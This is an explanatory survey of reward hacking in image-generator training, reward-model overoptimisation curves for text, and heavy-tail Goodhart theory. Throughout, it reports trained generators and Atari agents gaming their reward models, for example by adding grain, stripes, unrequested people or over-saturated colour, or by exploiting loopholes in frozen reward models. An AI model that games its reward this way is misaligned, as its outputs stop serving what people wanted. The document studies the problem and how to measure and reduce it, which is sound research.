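DRaFT, a method by Clark and colleagues, backpropagates the score's gradient through the sampling steps. This takes a lot of memory, so researchers often backpropagate through only the last one or two steps.

DDPO, by Black and colleagues, is a reinforcement learning method. A diffusion generator can add fresh random numbers at every denoising step, which makes each step a random choice whose probability depends on the generator's weights. The program makes a batch of pictures, scores them, and makes the steps behind high-scoring pictures more probable and those behind low-scoring pictures less probable. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, write the direction of the update as the average over pictures of

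A × (sum over steps of the gradient of ln p)

where p is the probability of the step that the generator took, and A is the picture's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose four lighthouse pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.37, so A is −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last picture's steps more likely and the first two pictures' steps less likely. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores doesn't affect A, because subtracting the mean removes it. A clipping rule also limits the change in each round. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, once a step has become 0.01% more probable than it was under the old weights, raising its probability further doesn't increase the training objective until the next round.

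For each picture, a gradient method uses the reward model to calculate how the score changes with every pixel value, while reinforcement learning uses only the score itself. This means reinforcement learning also works with scores that have no usable gradient, such as the number of requested objects that a detector finds.

Flow-GRPO adapts this approach to flow-matching generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which are closely related to diffusion models. These generators normally use no randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds some. It then compares each picture's score with the scores of other pictures from the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used a faster variant that trains on only the first three denoising steps, with 18 pictures for each of 32 prompts in every round.

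### Grain and near-identical pictures

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 to raise its ImageReward score, using about 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB. Besides ReFL, DRaFT and their own version of DDPO, they tested two methods that train the generator on its own pictures. Reward weighting uses pictures from the original generator and gives more weight to those with high scores. RAFT trains only on the best of the generator's latest pictures.

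For the human votes, five raters compared each pair of pictures, over 400 prompts. The two columns of scores are averages for DiffusionDB prompts.

| Training method | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | Rank in human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward weighting | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
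| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL raised the predicted reward most but came fourth of five with the raters. Reward weighting raised the reward about a quarter as much and came second. In the published examples, ReFL's pictures have too much detail and a fine grain that changes from pixel to pixel, which the researchers call high-frequency noise. The published pictures from DRaFT have the same fault.

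Zhang and colleagues also mention a different failure seen by Clark and colleagues, in which a generator trained with DRaFT on the aesthetic score collapsed into making very similar, high-scoring pictures. Any one of them might look fine, so the problem is visible only when someone generates several.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that access.

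### Does seeing the gradient make hacking worse?

The best support comes from comparing DRaFT with reinforcement learning, because they reached nearly the same ImageReward score, 0.818 and 0.845. DRaFT had the lower aesthetic score and did worse with the raters. ReFL is harder to compare because it reached a much higher score, 1.290, and reinforcement learning might also have produced grain at that score.

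But the two methods with similar scores also differed in their training losses. The reinforcement learning runs included an extra loss that kept training the generator to remove noise from ordinary pictures, which holds it near its original behaviour. DRaFT had no such loss. When Zhang and colleagues removed the extra loss from their own method, its pictures also turned grainy and less realistic, so reinforcement learning can produce this kind of fault without using the reward model's gradient. The extra loss doesn't fully explain the difference either, since the ReFL runs also trained on ordinary pictures and still produced grain.

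There is little mathematical reason to expect plain reinforcement learning and DRaFT to differ in kind. With enough images, the reinforcement learning update approaches the gradient of the average reward, which DRaFT also estimates when it backpropagates through every sampling step. Both methods therefore train the generator to raise the same score, including any errors in it.

Gradient methods and reinforcement learning may raise the score at very different speeds, though. Suppose a faint texture adds 0.01 to a picture's score, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. A gradient method can detect the texture's benefit from a single picture. Reinforcement learning has to compare pictures with and without the texture, and it needs about 6,400 pictures, half of each kind, to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.01. This would make reinforcement learning slower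 to exploit small errors but wouldn't prevent it from doing so. Zhang and colleagues made 2,048 pictures per round, and their training converged after about 1,000 rounds.

The shortened gradient path could be another cause of the grain. By the last few denoising steps, a picture's layout is mostly settled and the generator is filling in fine detail. ReFL and the shortened forms of DRaFT learn only from those steps, so they may change texture more than layout. This is a guess, because the same weights also control the earlier steps.

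Later work shows that training length also matters. Liu and colleagues used ReFL for 150 steps and found no obvious reward hacking, and a held-out PickScore rose along with the score they were optimising. Their Flow-GRPO run, which used only the reward model's scores and not its gradient, showed clear reward hacking by step 780. The two runs differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but the second shows that withholding the gradient is not enough to prevent hacking. A fair comparison would require training the same generator with each method, using the same reward model and extra losses, and then asking people to compare images with equal predicted reward.

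### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues ran a broad study of reward hacking under reinforcement learning, published in January 2026 as *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. They used two sizes, with about one billion and seven billion weights, and planned about 3,000 training steps for each of four rewards:

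- HPS v2, which they call HPS.
- Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the picture.
- ORM, a multimodal language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked other scores during training to see whether the gains carried over. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the pictures matched the prompt less well. The run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the published curves stop there. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, that reward rose steadily while the HPS and aesthetic scores fell. PickScore showed no consistent rise in any of the runs. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still had unrealistic, over-saturated colours.

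The pictures changed in ways that fit each reward. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes built around the named objects, where the objects are presumably easier to detect. Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

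### Rewards that miss malformed objects

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures to test whether the rewards could detect such faults. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and people had judged one free of faults and the other faulty. A model earned one point for scoring the fault-free picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Model | Fault-free picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
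|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The HPS result is therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the aesthetic predictor gave the faulty picture the higher score more often than chance would explain. Grounding DINO and ORM rarely got the order wrong, but each gave both pictures the same score on more than 70% of the pairs, so a generator trained on either would usually not raise its score by fixing a fault such as a bent racket.

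HPS did much worse here than HPS v2.1 did in *MJ-Bench*, where the two pictures in a pair differed only in the damage. In the new pairs, the pictures can also differ in colour and composition. For a prompt asking for a bird above a pair of scissors, HPS gave 0.280 to the fault-free picture and 0.299 to the faulty one. HPS may give a lower score to a picture with a damaged hand when everything else is equal, but still give the higher score to a more colourful picture with a bad hand. Training a generator requires the harder comparison, between pictures that differ in several ways, because the generator can change everything at once.

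### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the last model in the table, to try to fill the gap. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes pictures and text as input, whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The researchers improve only the question and keep the model's weights fixed. A program finds pictures the model misjudges with the current question, uses a language model to analyse the mistakes and write new versions, and keeps the versions that work best. One finished version covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The process needs only about 200 labelled examples. The researchers don't describe a separate set of test pairs, so the 80% may partly reflect tuning the question to the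 same pictures used to test it.

Tests not used in training are a better check of whether ArtifactReward improves a generator. Hong and colleagues used WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades pictures for consistency with the prompt (weighted 0.7 in the overall score), realism (0.2) and aesthetic quality (0.1).

| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
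| Janus-Pro-1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

"Untrained" means before training on any of these rewards. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller generator and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. Aesthetic quality fell in both cases, which the researchers attributed to less exaggerated colour. Realism also improved when they added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards. GPT-4o, a language model, did the grading in all these tests, so it and ArtifactReward may miss the same faults.

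Training on HPS alone improved the smaller generator on all three measures, despite the strange colours and malformed objects, but made the larger one worse overall. The smaller generator also improved, and the larger one also got worse, on a second benchmark that uses two specially trained language models as judges. A weak generator may have more room for real improvement before the errors in HPS start to matter.

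The malformed objects may not have come from the training. Hong and colleagues measured how faithful the pictures were to reality, and training on HPS lowered this score only slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the smaller generator and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the larger one. This suggests that HPS training mostly left existing faults in place, which still counts as reward hacking but is a milder failure than teaching a good generator to draw extra limbs. With ArtifactReward added, the scores rose to 0.930 and 1.068.

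### Unrequested people, cartoons and stripes

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the fast version of Flow-GRPO, using their reward model DiNa-LRM. DiNa-LRM is built from an image generator and scores the compressed picture before the decoder turns it into pixels. By step 780, after about 449,000 training pictures, Stable Diffusion sometimes added people when the prompt didn't mention any. It also drifted towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for realism.

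The researchers trace the added people to DiNa-LRM, which tends to give higher scores to pictures with people. It could have learned this from real human choices if people appeared more often in the winning pictures of its training comparisons. Adding a person would then raise the score even where nobody wanted one. The researchers also warn that scoring the compressed picture may miss some faults that appear only in the pixels. Penalties for moving away from the original generator delayed both patterns.

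Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that each reward model tends to produce its own artefacts. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with DRaFT, backpropagating through the last two steps, and compared the results under CLIP, HPS and two reward models from their own earlier work, ICT and HP. CLIP caused pixelated textures and lost detail. HPS caused over-saturated colour, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. HP caused faults along edges and harsh colour transitions. ICT did the least damage, making pictures too smooth and flat. Each reward model's artefacts looked much the same under different training set-ups.

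HPS also over-saturated the colours in Hong and colleagues' experiments, which used a different kind of generator and trained it by reinforcement learning. The colour problem therefore seems to come mainly from HPS itself. The vertical stripes are more likely to depend on the gradient, since Hong and colleagues don't report them.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

Ba and colleagues also argue that each prompt has its own highest score among acceptable pictures, and that reward hacking begins when training pushes the score past it. For example, a lighthouse at dusk might reach 1.5 without looking wrong, while an empty grey room might reach only 0.6. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed widely between prompts.

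They trace the problem to a common training loss, C − r, where r is the reward and C is a single upper limit for all prompts. If C is 2, they argue, the loss pushes the grey room towards a score that a faithful image of it can't reach, so the generator learns to exploit flaws in the reward model instead.

The harm comes from a loss that keeps falling however high the reward gets, so training never stops pushing the reward up. The constant C can't be the cause, because it has no effect on the gradient. Whether C is 0, 2 or 100, the loss falls by 1 for every rise of 1 in the reward, so training makes exactly the same changes. A loss of (0.6 − r)² would stop pushing when the grey room's reward reached 0.6, because its slope is zero there.

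Even so, a ceiling explains only the score at which training can start to go wrong. Training goes wrong only if the reward model overrates some bad pictures and the generator can learn to produce them. If the reward model were always right, no unacceptable picture would score above the best acceptable one, and training harder would do no harm. Different ceilings for different prompts are also unsurprising in a model trained only on comparisons, because comparisons don't set a zero point for each prompt's scores.

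One of Ba and colleagues' control experiments tests the idea fairly directly. They gave every prompt its own target for each of four rewards, based on the best of 50 pictures, and penalised the squared distance from that target. Only 10.8% of the resulting pictures beat the original generator's on all four rewards, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for ordinary training on weighted sums of the rewards. However, human judgements suggest that the separate targets helped somewhat, since annotators preferred pictures from the researchers' full method to those from separate targets 69% of the time, but to those from one of the weighted sums 80% of the time. The targets may also have held back real improvements, since a trained generator can make a better picture than the best of 50 from the original.

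Their other proposed cause is a weak reward model. In their tests, CLIP predicted human choices 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. They then trained the image generator on all four at once and had GPT-4o check the pictures every 100 steps. HPS caused a breakdown at step 200, so they removed it and went back to step 100. CLIP caused another at step 600. Training with ICT and HP continued to step 800 without a further breakdown.

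The order fits the idea only loosely, since HPS predicted human choices better than CLIP but broke down first. The researchers made ICT and HP, the two strong models, as well as one of the two datasets behind the accuracy figures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is also a poor guide to accuracy on the pictures a search will find. HPS and ImageReward predict human choices fairly well, but they scored 53% and 68% on Hong and colleagues' pairs.

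### Faults and changes of style

Researchers use "reward hacking" for both duplicated limbs and a drift towards anime, but the two require different evidence. Almost anyone who looked carefully would reject vertical stripes, a tennis racket that no one could hold, or a portrait with three arms. In these cases, the predicted reward clearly differs from the intended one.

Bright colour is harder to classify as either reward hacking or improvement. Zhang and colleagues say their trained generator favours fine detail, vivid colours and high contrast, and raters preferred its pictures to the original generator's 80.3% of the time. GPT-4o also rated Janus-Pro's pictures higher for aesthetic quality after HPS training. Some increase in colour may therefore be a real improvement for many viewers. It becomes reward hacking when the score keeps rising after people have begun to find the colours excessive.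 Only human votes at several stages of training can show where that happens.

Whether a change counts as a mistake also depends on the prompt. A cartoon is a reasonable answer to "a lighthouse at dusk" but a mistake if the user asked for a photograph. Liu and colleagues saw the drift only where the prompt left the style open, so a viewer judging one picture might have no complaint. Similarly, people may disagree about whether a stranger on the beach improves the lighthouse picture, but the stranger would be an error if the prompt asked for an empty beach.

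Other changes show up only across many pictures. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly a generator's pictures of people were spread over four groups of skin tone, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and about 0.87 means everyone is in the same group. Training on ImageReward alone raised the figure from 0.567 to 0.659. Each portrait could still be attractive and match its prompt, so a reward model that scores pictures one at a time can't penalise this loss of variety, however accurate it is. The researchers therefore added a reward calculated over whole batches. When they trained on ImageReward, skin-tone variety and object detection together, the figure fell to 0.499, but the average ImageReward score was also lower, at 0.701 compared with 0.783 when they trained on ImageReward alone.

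## Measuring the gap between predicted and intended reward

A program can record the predicted reward at every step of a search, but not the intended reward. Researchers can measure the gap only if they have a substitute for people's careful judgement. They have mostly used video game scores, larger reward models, or new human votes.

### What each stand-in misses

A game's score is exact and easy to read, but it may differ from what a person watching the game wants. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), contractors compared short clips of play. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so dropping the ball sometimes benefited the agent because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive.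 The game's score has no penalty for dying. The low game scores in these runs partly reflect the difference between the contractors' preferences and the games' scoring, so they overstate the reward model's errors.

Checkable answers can play the same role for text. The post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* reports that optimising too hard against a language model's score for "good reasoning" can lower the share of reasoning that is correct.

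The larger reward model is usually called a gold model. Researchers let it label pairs of answers, train smaller reward models on those labels, and treat the gold model's score as the true reward. The number of labels and measurements they can collect is then limited only by compute. But a gold model is itself a reward model, and a long search may produce answers unlike anything in its training data. If the gold model and the smaller model make the same mistake, the measured gap will be too small.

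Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They note that the measurements also leave out any difference between human labels and what people really want, which a gold model can't reveal. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

Fresh human votes are closest to the intended reward, but they are expensive and noisy. Suppose people prefer a generator's pictures to the original ones 73% of the time at one stage of training and 70% at a later stage. It takes about 1,800 votes per stage to show that this drop is probably real, at two standard errors. A curve with ten points would need 18,000 votes for just one reward model and one generator. People who vote quickly can also miss faults, and people who judge single pictures miss changes that show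 only across many.

### Atari agents and reward models that stopped learning

The earliest measurements for neural reward models used game scores. Christiano and colleagues normally collected new comparisons throughout training, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour. In one experiment, they used only comparisons gathered at the beginning, and the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

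The researchers attribute this result to the change in the agent's behaviour. As the agent improved, it reached situations that were rare in the early clips, and the reward model had learned only part of what mattered in them. Careless labelling can't explain the result, because a program chose the preferred clips by their true game reward.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test with reward models that had already worked. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using 6,800 labels per run and recordings of an expert player. A program again supplied the labels from the game score. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

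The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the first step, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. The published curves cover one run per game, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

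Imprecise timing was one source of loopholes. A clip lasted 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds, and the label applied to the whole clip. The reward model's totals matched the game's closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so it did not capture exactly when points were earned. As a hypothetical example, if the reward model gave reward just before the character picked up a jewel as well as when it did, an agent could collect reward by repeatedly approaching the jewel without taking it. Ibarz and colleagues say that agents can exploit imprecise timing in some games.

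Comparisons also carry little information about the size of a reward. A 10-point clip gets the same label when compared with an 11-point clip as with a 100-point clip. The reward model can learn the difference between the 11-point and 100-point clips only if other comparisons link them.

A frozen reward model that has guided one agent to a good score can still mislead the next, because the next agent may explore different behaviour. Developers usually train image generators against a frozen reward model too, such as HPS v2 or ImageReward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, the game score sometimes dropped, but only temporarily.

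### Overoptimisation curves for text

The Atari experiments showed that the gap can become large, and Gao and colleagues measured how it grows. Their gold model, which had 6 billion weights, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions by choosing the answer it scored higher in each pair. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers against each of these reward models and tracked the gold model's score, called the reference reward below.

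They used reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n selection, which keeps whichever of n answers has the highest predicted reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

R is the gain in reference reward, measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. The constant a determines how quickly the reward rises at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values of a and b.

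For best-of-n selection, the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the curve peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero. The divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers, and the gain is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
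| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Four answers per prompt already give more than half of the largest possible gain. The decline after the peak is slow. With a million answers, the language model has lost less than a fifth of the gain, and it would take about 200 billion to lose all of it. With these values, then, choosing too large an n mainly wastes computation.

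Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000 answers. They are more cautious about the reinforcement learning formula, which probably doesn't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

For reinforcement learning, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), or about 4.5, where the divergence is about 20 and the gain is 1.79. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them. One reason is that a language model can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score, such as its choice of synonyms. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore reflect mild optimisation under reinforcement learning but severe optimisation under best-of-n selection. Plots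 of the reference reward against the predicted reward looked much more alike for the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their curves bent down later. In the best-of-n example, halving b to 0.1 while keeping a at 1 would double the largest gain to 2.5. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but the reference reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

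The same kind of curve appears when there is no separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between the trained model's answers and human-written ones as the stand-in for intended reward. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. This makes it less likely that the shape in the original result is peculiar to one gold model.

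### How more comparisons move the peak

Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons raised the reference reward, but they couldn't fit a clean formula to the effect. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the reference reward substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

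Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the missing relationship. In their model, every possible answer has a reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently of all the others. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

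σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K reflects how far the language model may move. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model the data contain no information about any other answer. An optimiser can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

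With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.26. With a million comparisons it is 4.45, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. The formula also implies that developers should increase K with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. Each reward model then chose the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The researchers recorded the highest average reward that the gold model gave the chosen answers at any n. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a curve based on M and 80.3%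 for one based on √M.

The slow growth is more certain than its square-root form. For the same reward model, a curve based on plain ln M fit practically as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation. The square root fit clearly better only for the two larger reward models, which were trained on labels without noise. The search also stopped at 8,192 answers, so it would have missed any peak beyond that.

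The results were robust to noisy labels. In one version, the researchers drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels in the largest dataset. The peaks still followed the same trend, though less closely.

The theory gives a ceiling on the reference reward but doesn't explain why that reward falls after its peak. The theory's ideal reward model scores each answer at its average true reward given the comparisons, so it gives every answer outside the data an average score. Searching harder against such a model would bring no further gain but would do no harm. Real reward models can give an unfamiliar answer an extremely high score, which makes a decline possible.

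### The same measurement for images

The best-of-n formula for KL divergence doesn't depend on what the samples are, so it applies to pictures as well as text. Choosing the best of 64 pictures gives a divergence of 3.17. The human votes on the pictures that ImageReward and PickScore scored highest out of 64 therefore give one point on each model's overoptimisation curve. Both points are well above the starting level, but one point can't show whether the curve is still rising. Finding out would require human votes on the best of 4, 64, 1,000 and perhaps 60,000 pictures for the same prompts.

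A gold model would be cheaper, and a held-out scorer already serves as a rough one, though it and the reward model it checks often share errors from CLIP. The values of a and b for text can't be applied to images, because they changed even between reward models of different sizes within one experiment. But trained image generators show the same general pattern, in which predicted rewards keep rising after held-out scores or human judgements have stopped improving.

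### Selection when errors follow a bell curve

Why should the reference reward rise at first and then fall? Part of the answer is ordinary statistics. Write the predicted reward as quality plus error, and suppose the two are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an output with predicted reward s is then

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

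If quality and error have equal variances, quality accounts for half of any extreme score on average. An output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the standard deviation of the error is half that of quality, quality's expected share of the score rises to 80%.

Selecting the output with the highest score improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. If quality and the error in the score each have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of about 3.55 and an expected quality of about 1.77. The best-scoring of 10,000 has an expected score of about 5.45 and an expected quality of about 2.72. The expected gap between score and quality grows from 1.77 to 2.72, even though expected quality also rises. Under these assumptions, expected quality keeps rising as the search covers more outputs.

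The curves Gao and colleagues measured do turn down, so at least one assumption must be wrong for their reward models. The errors might have a different distribution or depend on quality.

### Selection under heavy tails

Some quantities produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve would. The heights of adults follow something close to a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Financial returns are different, and one day's loss can exceed those of many ordinary days combined. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

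exp(t × x) × P(value > x) grows without limit for every t above 0.

Light-tailed distributions, including the bell curve, don't have this property.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As an example, suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A program keeps only outputs whose predicted reward is above some threshold. The table compares the average quality of these outputs with the average when the error follows the same bell curve as quality.

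| Threshold for predicted reward | Average quality, bell-curve error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, stricter selection raises average quality up to a point and then lowers it again. An output can reach a score of 10 through high quality or a large error. A quality near 10 has a probability of less than 1 in 10²², while an error above 10 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so almost every output that passes has ordinary quality and a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, average quality returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

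Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. In the example, one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training raises that to one in a thousand, the average predicted reward rises by about 1.5, because the average error among these outputs is 1,500. Yet the divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two samples. Training could get the same increase with even less divergence by making still rarer and more extreme outputs slightly more common. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there is a model with an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With a light-tailed reward, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward.

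This theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Training can make an output more common only after sampling it, and an output with a probability of one in a billion will rarely be sampled. Kwa and colleagues think that when developers subtract a fixed multiple of the divergence from the reward, training is more likely to raise both reward and divergence than to find one of these low-divergence solutions.

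### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from two open text reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also gave Starling 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores for random tokens looked close to a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, because they had one outlier and a heavier tail than a bell curve, but other checks were consistent with a light tail. The researchers consider Llama's text the more relevant case, because developers start from a language model rather than from random tokens.

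Sampling can miss rare extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. Llama's text scored 0.33 on average, and the best sequence found scored 2.24. That sequence was so unlike Llama's normal output that producing it just 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 but give a divergence of about 13.35. Choosing the best of roughly 1.7 million ordinary answers would give the same divergence.

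These tests favour light tails, but they measure the tail of the score, and the theorems concern the tail of the error. A heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed too, so a light-tailed score is good but indirect evidence that the error is light-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

If the errors of text reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails probably don't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect the curves fall because error and quality depend on each other. A feature that causes a large positive error may also make the output worse. The grain in pictures from some trained generators might be an example, if it raised their ImageReward scores while making them less attractive.

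Selecting the highest-scoring outputs can fail when errors depend on quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2, and all other outputs have no error. An output without error needs quality above 10 to score above 10, which practically never happens. An output with quality between −1 and 1 needs an error of about 9 or more, which is also rare but vastly more likely. The highest scores therefore belong almost entirely to outputs with quality below 1, although both quality and error are light-tailed.

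Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation based on the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and a search will then make answers longer than anyone wants. They attribute most of the decline, and therefore the constant b, to failures of this kind outside the training data. They attribute the constant a partly to the bell-curve effect, which makes the reference reward rise more slowly than the predicted one. Neither group tested these explanations by separating the errors by type, so they remain plausible interpretations of the curves.

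The image reward models HPS and PickScore give scores within fixed limits, so their scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. ImageReward's scores are roughly bell-shaped, which also suggests light tails. This is mildly reassuring about selecting images from a generator's usual output, but it is little evidence about gradient searches.

### Low average error and high regret

Even a reward model with bounded scores and a tiny average error can lead a search to a bad output. Regret measures how much worse the chosen output is than the best one available.

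Suppose the true quality of pictures follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores every picture at its true quality, except for one in 100,000, which has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 10. The average error is only 0.0001. In a test with 10,000 pairs of pictures, the chance that any pair contains such a picture is about 18%, so the reward model would most likely get a perfect result.

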